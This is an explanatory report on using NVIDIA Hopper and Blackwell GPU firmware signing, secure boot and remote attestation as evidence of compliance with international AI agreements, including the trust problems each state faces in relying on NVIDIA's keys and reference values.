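# NVIDIA's signed GPU firmware and attestation services as evidence of compliance with AI agreements

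## What an attestation report is, and why a state might be asked to rely on one

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer, or a chip inside one, gives a distant party a signed account of what it is and what software it has loaded. Much of the demand for it comes from cloud computing, where customers rent machines they never see and want some assurance that the operator has not tampered with them. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI processors, offers it on its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that carry out the same operations on many numbers at once). A GPU of the Hopper or Blackwell generation can issue an attestation report, which lists cryptographic fingerprints of the chip's settings and its firmware, the software that runs on small control processors inside the chip, below the operating system and its drivers. The GPU signs the report with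 a key unique to that chip.

Under several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI, one state would use these reports to judge whether another state's data centres comply with a treaty. This is more demanding than commercial use, because a cloud customer distrusts the machine's operator but is usually content to trust NVIDIA, while a government may distrust both. That matters because NVIDIA designs the chip, signs its firmware, certifies its key and publishes the values that a correct report should contain.

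### Why an agreement on AI might turn to chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. It argues that without verification, states may have to forgo deals that both sides would prefer because, as in a prisoner's dilemma, neither can count on the other to cooperate. It cites the end of the Cold War as a precedent, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic arms control agreements and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

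Computation is harder to monitor than missiles because satellites and intelligence services can find a large data centre and its power supply, but can give little reliable detail about what the machines inside are computing. Finding that out requires the host's cooperation. Of the main inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing hardware), only hardware is physical, and Harack and colleagues think it is the easiest to place under controls that others can check. They still judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that all parties have checked.

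NVIDIA's reports are attractive by comparison because the chips that produce them are already in use. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers whether treaty verification could develop from commercial products that companies already have reason to build and secure. It gives the hypothetical example of a company that declares a data centre of 10,000 GPUs and claims to run only a particular set of finished models there and to train no new ones.

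The running example in this report is a site of 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs, which a host state has declared under an agreement that limits what may run there. The GPUs send attestation reports to a verifying state, which must decide whether to believe them. At Gloria Z's rough figure of 10^15 operations per second for each GPU, the site performs 10^19 operations per second. It would take a little over a day to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by MIRI.

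### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

The report from a GPU at that site uses hashes to identify the firmware the chip has loaded. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three properties expected of an approved hash function: it should be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, to work back from a hash to an input, or to find a second input that matches the hash of a given one. The last property matters most here, because a host state that wanted to run altered firmware under the approved version's hash would need such a second input. For SHA-384, one of the approved functions, NIST puts the strength against this attack at 384 bits, which means roughly 2^384 attempts, more than any computer will ever make. When a device records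 the hash of a piece of its firmware, or of a setting, the record is called a measurement.

A hash doesn't show who computed it, so anyone who knows the approved value can copy it into a file and send it. Digital signatures address this problem. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer has a private key, which makes signatures and must stay secret, and a related public key, which anyone can use to check them. In practice the signer usually hashes the message and signs the hash. If one bit of the message changes afterwards, the check fails. The recipient can also show the signed message to a third party as evidence of its origin, which could be useful to a state that wanted to bring a complaint before others.

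All of this depends on the private key staying secret. Anyone with a stolen copy can make signatures that no check can distinguish from genuine ones, and NIST warns that an implementation can conform to its standard and still be insecure. The mathematics is therefore probably the least doubtful part of an attestation report, and rival governments have far more reason to argue about the custody of the keys.

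The verifying state also needs to know that a public key belongs to a real GPU and not to a program on somebody's laptop. It can check this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. A second key signs the certificate, another certificate identifies the holder of that second key, and the chain continues up to a root certificate that the checker has decided in advance to accept. For an NVIDIA GPU, the chain ends at NVIDIA's own certificate authority. Without a chain, as Gloria Z notes, a valid signature shows only that some key signed the hash. An issuer can later revoke a certificate, for instance because a key has leaked, so a careful checker also looks up its current status, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

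A host state might also run approved firmware on a GPU on Monday, save that day's report, and send it again on Friday after changing the firmware. The standard defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The party checking the report sends the nonce to the device, which includes it in what it signs. If the numbers match, the device signed the report after the nonce was sent. However, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, points out that a device may have recorded its measurements long before it signs them, for example when it started up. A matching nonce therefore doesn't show how old the measurements are.

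### What the first link rests on

A chip loads its software in stages. When it powers on, fixed code in read-only memory loads a first piece of firmware, which loads the next, and so on. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one and records the result before handing over control, and the design must prevent a stage from altering what the previous stage recorded about it. Tampering with a stage therefore shows up in the record, provided that the stage before it was sound.

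Nothing measures the first stage, called the root of trust, which consists of the hardware, fixed code and keys that every later check depends on. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." In a GPU, the root of trust lies in circuitry and keys that NVIDIA put there, and a distant party who wants to rely on it has to accept someone else's assurance that it is sound.

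### Confidential computing

NVIDIA built attestation into its GPUs mainly to support confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines this as protecting data in use by running the computation in a hardware-based, attested environment (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). Such an environment offers some assurance that outsiders cannot read or change the data inside it, or change the code. Outsiders can include the operating system, the administrators, the machine's owner and anyone else with physical access to it. The protection has to start in hardware because a breach in any layer of a computer can undermine the layers above.

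A GPU cannot provide all of this alone. As Intel (2026) explains in the documentation for its own attestation service, NVIDIA's scheme depends on a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. The confidential VM and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt the traffic between them. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, anyone who wants to protect a workload must trust at least two parties, the one responsible for the code and the maker of the hardware. Because NVIDIA's scheme also relies on the CPU, its users must trust the CPU's maker as well.

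A treaty on AI has to be verifiable without exposing states' secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that future agreements may have to cover even military and intelligence uses of AI, where no host state would let foreign inspectors read the code or the data. A hash partly solves this problem, because inspectors can use it to recognise a program they already know without receiving a copy from the site.

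The designers of confidential computing had commercial adversaries in mind. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make access by a machine's owner no longer "an economically or logically viable attack", and concedes that nation states may weigh the costs of an attack differently. It also usually excludes two kinds of attack: long or invasive physical work on a chip, and interference during manufacture or when the factory installs the keys. A hospital that rents cloud machines can accept those exclusions, but they cover much of what a suspicious government would want to ask about.

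### Who does what in an attestation

The Confidential Computing Consortium lays out a typical exchange in six steps.

1. The checking software and the device open a secure channel.
2. The checking software sends a challenge, which contains the nonce.
3. The device passes the challenge to its trusted hardware and requests evidence of its state.
4. The trusted hardware gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge.
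5. The device returns the signed evidence.
6. The checking software verifies the signature, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that they should equal.

This exchange depends on more parties than the two that take part in it. Birkholz and colleagues, writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, named the roles these parties play, and most of the field has adopted those names. The table applies five of these roles to the running example.

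| Role | Task | At the site of 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | Each GPU |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | NVIDIA's cloud service, or checking software that someone else runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The verifying state |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably | NVIDIA, through its certificates |
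| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that count as correct | NVIDIA |

Somebody must also write the rules the verifier uses to pass or fail a device, and the rules the relying party uses to decide how to act on the result. One organisation may hold several roles, which the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allows.

NVIDIA holds three of the five. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three services. One stores the reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks a report against those files and returns a signed verdict, and an OCSP service provides the status of certificates. The IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* adds that users can obtain reference values and endorsements from a single public NVIDIA address. Elsewhere NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent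 confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified, but this confirmation, though independent of whoever operates the machine, is hardly independent of NVIDIA.

Using a different verifier removes only part of this dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's service checks the CPU evidence itself, but by default it forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and includes NVIDIA's result in its own. If NRAS is unavailable, a customer who requests a combined CPU and GPU result gets an error. Intel can also check GPU evidence with a local component, but that component still depends on NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status. The verifying state could therefore run the verifier itself and still rely on NVIDIA for all the data it checks the evidence against.

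### The same site in two countries

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but the verifying state still has to decide whether to trust the system. The doubts it should weigh depend a good deal on where the 10,000 GPUs are located.

Suppose the GPUs are in the United States and a rival such as China must trust their attestation reports. The United States then has the GPUs on its territory and also has jurisdiction over NVIDIA, which endorses them and defines their correct state. Gloria Z thinks parties to a treaty would probably refuse to rely only on hardware vendors headquartered in one country. The rival would need to know whether the American government could obtain false reports with valid signatures, either through NVIDIA or without its knowledge, and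 whether outsiders could detect this.

If the site is instead in the rival's territory, the reports go to the United States or to a group of states. The United States has less reason than the rival to suspect NVIDIA, but the host state controls the buildings, and its engineers and laboratories have access to the chips for as long as they like. The reports are then reliable only if a GPU can keep its keys secret and its measurements accurate when its owner is a government determined to falsify them.

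In that second arrangement, the host state has its own worry, because it would be running chips whose firmware only an American company can sign and sending details of the chips' condition abroad. Birkholz and colleagues caution that such details help attackers, who can choose their attacks better once they know that a device runs a vulnerable version of its firmware. The host state would have to agree to let the chips send reports before the verifying state could judge any.

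## The firmware inside the GPU and how it is signed, loaded and updated

An attestation report contains hashes of the GPU's firmware, which consists of several programs. These run on control processors, which are separate from the thousands of small cores that do the GPU's arithmetic. The control processors start the chip, divide up its memory, handle its encryption keys and carry out commands from the rest of the computer. NVIDIA writes their code, keeps nearly all of the source secret, and signs the finished files so that the chip will reject any others. If a verifying state believes a report from the site of 10,000 GPUs, it can conclude that this code is running there. How much that should reassure it depends on what the code can do and how much anyone outside NVIDIA knows about it.

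### The control processors

For many years NVIDIA used its own control processor, the Falcon. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers Ampere (the generation before Hopper) and earlier chips, Falcons are microcontrollers that handle security tasks, start-up and power management. Each runs code at one of three privilege levels. Code at the highest level, "heavy secure", can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature before running it. Code at the two lower levels is usually signed too, but another Falcon that is already running heavy-secure code checks those signatures. Trust on these older chips therefore starts in read-only memory and passes through a small amount of heavy-secure code to everything else.

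In 2016 NVIDIA began to move its controllers to RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor understands. According to InfoconDB's *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, an abstract for a talk that NVIDIA engineers gave at the DEF CON security conference, each chipset now has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores. If that range holds for data-centre GPUs, the site in the running example has between 100,000 and 400,000 of these cores. The abstract also describes a proprietary security architecture that NVIDIA built in-house "from scratch". It includes NVIDIA's own secure boot and separation kernel, a small program that keeps pieces of software on the same processor from interfering with each other. Some controllers contain a RISC-V core that can also run Falcon code, and the kernel documentation still uses the name Falcon for them.

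The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the first processor to start inside a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust. It starts running from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the CPU, and finishes starting up before a driver loads. Its main function is to control whether the next piece of firmware may run.

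The FSP also gives access to the chip's settings, which NVIDIA's engineers call knobs. These include confidential computing mode, memory error correction, and the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at later starts. Changing a knob doesn't require new firmware, so two GPUs with identical firmware can behave differently. An attestation report that covered only the code would miss the difference, which is one reason to measure settings too.

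The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip once it is running. RISC-V International, the body behind the RISC-V standard, describes it as a 64-bit processor that sits between the driver and the GPU's control registers and translates the driver's general commands into detailed changes to the hardware. To do this, it has full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100 (a Hopper GPU) by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, adds that in confidential mode the GSP takes part in the exchange that creates the shared secret from which all the session keys derive. A flaw in GSP firmware, or something its maker had deliberately put there, could affect any workload on the chip, so a suspicious government would probably ask to inspect this firmware first.

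The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles many of the tasks specific to confidential computing. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's patents and their own experiments that it sets aside the protected region of GPU memory and switches the chip into confidential mode. It can decrypt and verify data from the confidential VM, but it can't encrypt, so separate copy engines encrypt outgoing data. It can also check signed commands, wipe memory released by programs, and trigger a reset that deletes the session keys. SEC2 has to handle input from more sources than the GSP does. The GSP communicates only with the driver in the operating system's kernel, whereas ordinary programs can also reach SEC2 through the software library they use to run work on the GPU.

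Some of the firmware that these processors need is stored in flash memory on the circuit board, in a collection called the VBIOS (video BIOS). The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes it as a series of images that start-up code on the GPU reads to start various microcontrollers before any driver is present. Its example, an Ampere chip, has a standard image that any PC could recognise, another with a graphics driver, and two that hold secure firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that one program in the secure firmware runs at the heavy-secure level and verifies other firmware after each reset. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP does part of this work instead. Since the flash is outside the GPU chip, someone with physical access to the board can rewrite it, and only the signature check prevents the processors from running the rewritten contents.

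### Which parts outsiders can read

NVIDIA has published the source of several components, but they all run on the CPU.

| Component | Where it runs | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver, and the driver that moves data between CPU and GPU memory | CPU, inside the confidential VM | Open |
| nvTrust, a set of tools for configuring and attesting GPUs | CPU | Open |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver, through which programs use the GPU | CPU, inside the confidential VM | Closed |
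| GSP firmware | GPU | Closed; NVIDIA distributes signed binaries |
| FSP and SEC2 firmware | GPU | Closed |
| Read-only start-up code | GPU | Closed |

The Linux kernel documentation for Nova, a newer open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, adds a good deal of detail about the formats and start-up steps that a driver developer has to know. However, it is partly an outside account. The page on secure firmware states that all its information comes from public drivers and documents, and the VBIOS page notes that the reason for having two secure-firmware images "is not clear".

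Gu and colleagues also couldn't observe the control processors directly, so they altered the open drivers to record each message sent to a processor, and replaced the closed software on the CPU with modified libraries. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, whose claims are abstract enough to cover many possible designs. Their account of the firmware is therefore inferred from its external behaviour, and would omit any function that didn't show up in the recorded messages.

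NVIDIA hasn't always filled gaps in its documentation when asked. In the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user who had found references to the copy engines and SEC2 in the driver asked how they worked together. NVIDIA replied that these were internal names for parts of the silicon and that it did not document them further, though it offered to look into more specific requests. A customer can accept that answer, but an inspector who has to certify to a foreign ministry what the chip does would have trouble with it.

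### How a Hopper GPU starts

On some boards, an external root-of-trust chip starts before the GPU. In the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a respondent whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer says the H100 boot order is the external chip, if the board has one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2.

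The external chip is a controller made by Microchip, another American company. It authenticates the FSP's firmware before the FSP's own read-only code authenticates it again. The external chip also controls the flash memory, including which updates may be written to it, and can issue attestations of itself and the flash contents over a separate channel. The respondent regards it as the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first.

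A second check helps against somebody who has tampered with the flash, but it helps less against NVIDIA, since presumably both checks accept whatever NVIDIA has signed. The external chip also has its own firmware, so a verifying state would need to keep track of that too and consider another supplier.

Once the FSP is ready, it waits for the driver to supply firmware for the GSP. This firmware comes in two parts, a small first stage called GSP-FMC and a larger one, GSP-RM (for "Resource Manager"), which runs the chip from then on. Gu and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps.

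1. The driver unpacks both files and places them in ordinary, unprotected computer memory. It also works out how much GPU memory the firmware will need and writes down the sizes.
2. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message, which gives the location of the first stage in memory together with its hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the first stage into the GPU and verifies the signature. If the check succeeds, the first stage begins to run.
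4. The first stage reserves GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it, and verifies that file too.
5. The first stage directs the GSP to the beginning of GSP-RM, which takes over.

The FSP copies the first stage before checking it because the files begin in memory that the machine's operator may be able to change at any moment. If it checked the first stage before copying it, an attacker could swap the file between the two steps. Copying first ensures that the chip checks the same bytes it will run.

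The signature in the second step uses RSA with a 3,072-bit key, and the hash is SHA-384. In RSA, the signer chooses two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product n along with a number e. The primes make it easy to compute a private number d such that raising to the power d undoes raising to the power e, mod n. To sign a hash h (after padding it to a standard length), the signer computes s = h^d mod n, the remainder after dividing h^d by n. Anyone can compute s^e mod n and check whether the result is h. Nobody has found a practical way to get d from n and e without factoring n, and a 3,072-bit n is far beyond any published factoring effort.

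The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the FSP needs a separate way to check that the key belongs to NVIDIA. If it accepted any key, a host state could sign its own firmware and send the matching key with it. Manufacturers usually store a hash of the permitted key in read-only memory or in fuses, tiny links that they burn once and nobody can restore. NVIDIA presumably does something similar. In that case, a few dozen bytes fixed at manufacture permanently determine whose firmware the GPU will run, and the GPU's owner cannot change them.

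Ampere's procedure was more complicated. The driver had to extract code from the VBIOS and manage two control processors through several stages. SEC2's read-only memory checked a loader, which ran on SEC2 and then checked GSP-RM. Later the GSP had to pause its own work and run a different program to load SEC2's regular software. Hopper replaced this with a single exchange of messages between the driver and the FSP, which leaves fewer places for a mistake. It also moved more of the process inside the GPU, where outsiders can't watch it. Gu and colleagues could follow the loading of the GSP because the driver takes part in it, but the final step described on the forum, from the GSP to SEC2, happens within the chip, and they call that step opaque.

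### Blackwell, and the uncertain division of labour

Public sources disagree about how Blackwell GPUs start. Gu and colleagues conclude from their reading of NVIDIA's driver that, beginning with Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, by a process much like the one that uses the FSP. They suggest that NVIDIA may be gradually consolidating early security functions in SEC2. The Linux kernel documentation treats Hopper and Blackwell together and states that there is "no SEC2 involvement" in the sequence. Both could be right if different Blackwell chips start differently, since the name covers a range of products, but neither source establishes which process a particular data-centre model uses. The sources also disagree about the abbreviation FMC, which Gu and colleagues expand as "First Mutable Code", meaning the first code in the chain that NVIDIA can still change, and the kernel documentation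 expands as "Falcon Microcontroller".

The sources also disagree about which processor signs attestation reports. Gu and colleagues found that speakers at NVIDIA's 2023 GTC conference said that the FSP signs the reports and sets up confidential mode. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing both. According to the forum reply, one partition of the GSP's firmware composes the attestation message and another signs it.

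Gu and colleagues think it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 does these jobs, because both are inside the boundary that the user has to trust anyway. That seems correct for a cloud customer who trusts NVIDIA. For a rival state, I would put more weight than they do on the confusion over which one does them, because a government that wanted to review the code that signs reports would first have to know which firmware to ask for. Such a government also hasn't been able to check any of the code inside the boundary.

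### What NVIDIA's signature proves

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says that secure boot lets a GPU run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. It concludes that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware".

This helps a verifying state whose rival owns the GPUs. The rival may flash a new VBIOS or try to update the GPU's other firmware, and Gu and colleagues count both among the attacks that NVIDIA's design should withstand. As long as the checks work, the rival can't install its own firmware to falsely report a compliant configuration, because it has no key to sign it with.

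But a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes. It doesn't show what the firmware does. If a version of GSP-RM contained an undocumented command that left part of the GPU's memory unprotected, the signature would still be valid, the hash would still match NVIDIA's reference value, and the attestation report would show no problem. This would be true whether the command was a programmer's mistake, a leftover from testing, or something a government had requested.

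The check also happens only when the firmware loads. An attacker who finds a flaw in signed firmware may be able to exploit it later by sending input that the code mishandles, and the hash taken at start-up would still be correct. Preventing changes to the code doesn't always stop this, because an attacker can sometimes make the original instructions do something harmful by corrupting the data they work on.

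Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a newly started machine has so far "implicitly trusted" its hardware vendors to have done the right thing, and they present attestation as the way to confirm that they have. For NVIDIA's firmware this confirmation is rather circular, since a match with NVIDIA's own reference values shows only that the GPU runs what NVIDIA released. It doesn't show whether NVIDIA should have released it, and possible deliberate misuse of NVIDIA's signing key needs separate treatment.

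### Updates and the limits on going back

Firmware reaches the GPU by two routes. The GSP's firmware normally comes with the driver, which supplies it each time it starts the GPU, so installing a new driver usually changes the firmware too. The VBIOS and the firmware for the external root-of-trust chip are stored on the board, and operators update them with separate bundles.

A verifying state would therefore have to approve combinations of versions. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) pairs driver 580.65.06 with minimum VBIOS versions that depend on the GPU model. The H100 and H200 need 96.00.D9, which is part of the HGX Hopper FW 1.8.0 bundle. The H20 and H800, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, have different minimums, and the Blackwell B200 needs a version from another series. The notes show that the confidential mode extends to chips made for China, which is useful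 if China is the host state. However, the list of acceptable versions would grow with every model on the site.

Other server components also have firmware. The bundle in NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*, for its DGX H100 and H200 servers, includes firmware for the switches that connect the GPUs, a management controller, a programmable logic chip and the external root of trust. An agreement would have to specify which of these could affect compliance with its limits and which inspectors could safely ignore.

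A firmware file's signature remains valid even after someone discovers a flaw in the file. If a GPU accepted every version that NVIDIA had ever signed, its owner could reinstall a flawed one and exploit the flaw without forging a signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur list such rollback attacks among the threats that confidential mode should resist. Manufacturers commonly prevent them with a one-way counter in the chip. Certain updates raise the counter, and the chip then rejects any firmware with a lower number.

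NVIDIA is less explicit about its own method. A note in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of confidential computing that, from HGX Hopper FW 1.8.0 onwards, downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. The difference matters if the customer is a government, whose own engineers might not need NVIDIA's help.

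Even a strict hardware limit would apply only to GPUs already updated to 1.8.0. The host state could leave some of its 10,000 machines on an older version from the start, and no counter would prevent this. The verifying state would have to set a minimum version and reject reports from anything below it. This would work only if the older firmware still reports its version accurately.

Keeping firmware secure also conflicts with giving foreign experts time to examine it. Suppose both states spent a year studying version 1.7.1 and agreed it was acceptable. If NVIDIA then released 1.8.0 to fix a serious security flaw, they could keep a version they understood but knew to be vulnerable, or move to one neither had studied, after which they might be unable to go back. Ordinary maintenance also creates pressure to update. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes describe a fault in version 1.6.0, fixed in 1.7.0,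 that could make a GPU disappear from the computer's internal connection during a power cycle. The host state can't write such a fix itself, so it depends on NVIDIA for as long as it runs the chips.

### How much evidence there is that the firmware is sound

Most of the positive evidence concerns formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program has a given property. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe immutability and formal verification as the foundation of a root of trust, but do not say which parts of the GPU NVIDIA has verified. AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language built for this kind of proof, provides more detail. In *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra*, a talk at an NVIDIA conference, AdaCore employee Ochem (2020) dates NVIDIA's interest in SPARK for its most sensitive firmware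 to 2018.

According to AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security Critical Software Development*, NVIDIA now uses SPARK to show that its most critical components are free of runtime errors and to prove that its root-of-trust software conforms to its specification. One such runtime error is writing beyond the end of a buffer, the area of memory reserved for incoming data. If a buffer has L positions, a SPARK tool must prove that every position i the program uses satisfies 0 ≤ i < L for every possible input, whereas testing can only try some inputs. Ruling out these errors is valuable because attackers have used them for decades to take control of programs.

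In one of the projects, AdaCore and NVIDIA used SPARK to write a library for part of the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), the industry standard for how a device exchanges keys and attestation messages. NVIDIA planned to build the library into its firmware. The library is a sensible place to concentrate the effort because it interprets messages from a computer that an adversary may control.

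The evidence has limits that matter more to a state than to a customer. AdaCore has a commercial interest in the success story, and its own account of NVIDIA's DEF CON talk, by Bristol, refers to "selected" firmware components, which leaves the rest unproved. A proof of conformance shows only that the code matches its specification, so if the specification includes a hidden command, the proof will confirm that the command works as intended. Proving that a program has no buffer overflows does not rule out a back door either. Outsiders cannot repeat the proofs because the tools need the source code, which NVIDIA keeps closed.

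The study by Gu and colleagues is the most detailed outside examination discussed here, but it covered the system around the firmware, not the firmware's source code. They found weaknesses in how data passes between the CPU and the GPU and reported them to NVIDIA's security team. Their H100s ran VBIOS version 96.00.61, well below the 96.00.D9 that NVIDIA later set as its minimum. An outside review of firmware goes out of date with each release, so the parties to a treaty that relied on such reviews would have to pay for new ones repeatedly. Governments might give more weight to formal certification by an independent laboratory, but Nertney and Mandakolathur leave certifications outside the scope of their white paper.

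NVIDIA publishes some faults. Its August 2025 release notes, for example, describe a fault in a setting that normally stops a GPU in confidential mode from accepting work until the user has attested it. In developer mode, the setting permits work from the start. NVIDIA advises users to attest the GPU first, because the report identifies developer mode and the check then fails. Attestation catches this fault only if someone requests a report before sending work.

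Secure boot has failed on earlier NVIDIA processors. Researchers have found flaws in start-up code stored in read-only memory. Such memory is a good root of trust because it cannot be changed, but this also meant that NVIDIA could correct the flaws only by making new chips. A comparable flaw in the first code the FSP runs would affect every GPU of that design at the site.

The signing keys are a separate point of failure, and NVIDIA has had some stolen before. In February 2022 an extortion group, Lapsus$, stole a large amount of NVIDIA's internal data and leaked part of it, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. NVIDIA had used these to sign Windows software such as drivers. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA's software.

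Those keys would almost certainly have been useless for signing GPU firmware. Windows accepts a driver if its certificate leads back to an authority that Microsoft recognises, while the GPU checks firmware against a key that NVIDIA chose when it made the chip. The theft is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forge GPU firmware, but better evidence that intruders could reach signing keys on NVIDIA's network. A foreign intelligence service would have more time and money than Lapsus$ did. NVIDIA may well guard its firmware keys much more closely, but a rival government would want to see how before relying on them.

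## How the GPU produces a signed report about itself

Suppose the verifying state asks one of the site's 10,000 GPUs, an H100, for an attestation report. The GPU has to record what it has loaded and sign that record with a key that the verifying state can trace back to NVIDIA.

### Two keys in each GPU

When NVIDIA manufactures a GPU, it burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses, and nobody can change it. According to Gu and colleagues' reading of NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can access the key. NVIDIA makes a broader claim about Blackwell, that the private signing key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. If this is right, a host state could replace all the software on a machine and still not obtain the key.

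The identity key doesn't sign the reports. The GPU uses it to certify a second key pair, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret s and measurements m of some of its firmware:

attestation key = F(s, m)

Gu and colleagues write only that the GPU mixes the two mathematically, so the exact form of F is unclear. F must at least be infeasible to compute without s. If the measured firmware changes, m changes too, and the GPU derives a different attestation key. Altered firmware therefore can't use the approved version's key, if the start-up code measured it correctly. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results its checking software returns, includes the result of a related test, which checks whether a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

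A firmware update can give a GPU a new attestation key, but its device identity stays the same, so the verifying state's inventory of the site should list device identities rather than keys. The verifying state should also confirm that 10,000 reports come from 10,000 different identities, because otherwise one compliant GPU could produce the reports for many others.

### The certificate chain

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. Gu and colleagues traced where the checking software gets each of them on an H100.

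| Certificate | Key it certifies | Signer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The GPU, with its device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The device identity key | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioner authority's key | NVIDIA's model authority | Kernel driver |
| Model | The model authority's key | NVIDIA's root authority | Kernel driver |
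| Root | The root authority's key | Itself | Kernel driver, but the checking software substitutes its own copy |

The certificates come from a driver that runs on the host state's machine. The checking software can safely accept the driver's copies of the provisioner and model certificates because each needs a valid signature from the authority above it, so a dishonest driver could withhold them but couldn't forge them. The root certificate is self-signed, however, so a host state could create its own root and build a complete false chain beneath it. The checking software therefore discards the driver's copy of the root.

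NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose root file is missing to reinstall the attestation software, which suggests that the trusted copy comes with that software. The verifying state should obtain that copy by a route that the host state can't interfere with.

The checking software works up from the device identity certificate to the root, using NVIDIA's OCSP service to check whether each certificate is still valid. In a sample result for Blackwell GPUs that Intel published in June 2026, the GPU's certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999. If someone extracted a key from such a GPU, the GPU's certificates would in effect stay valid until NVIDIA revoked them. A valid chain shows only that NVIDIA's certificate authorities certified a key. Whether they could certify a key that isn't inside a real GPU is a separate problem.

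### From the request to the signature

The request and the report follow the SPDM standard. NVIDIA uses the measurement response message from SPDM 1.1 as its attestation report. The kernel driver sends the request, and the GSP returns the report. For the H100 in the example, the exchange would go as follows.

1. The verifying state generates a random nonce of 32 bytes and sends it to software in the confidential VM.
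2. That software passes the nonce to NVIDIA's management library, which hands it to the kernel driver.
3. The driver puts the nonce in an SPDM request for signed measurements and sends the request to the GSP.
4. The GPU assembles its measurements, adds the version information, and signs the result with the attestation key.
5. The driver returns the report, and the software sends it to the verifying state together with the certificate chain.

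A 32-byte nonce has 2^256 possible values, so a host state that had stored old reports would have no realistic chance of being sent a nonce that matched one of them.

Google Cloud describes the raw report as containing both the SPDM request and the response, and under the SPDM standard the signature covers both. Let Q be the request, which contains the nonce, and R the response without its signature. The GPU then computes

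signature = Sign(private attestation key, H(Q ‖ R))

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that one message follows directly after the other. For its networking devices, NVIDIA (2025) specifies SHA-384 as the hash function and a 384-bit elliptic curve for signatures. The GPU probably uses the same pair, since the hashes in its reports are 48 bytes long, which is 384 bits.

### The 64 records

Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in an H100's report. Each record has an identifying index number, a field for the measurement format, a size, and a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If all 64 hashes were 48 bytes long, they would take up 3,072 bytes per GPU, or about 31 megabytes for one round of reports from the whole site. Even daily reports would therefore need very little bandwidth.

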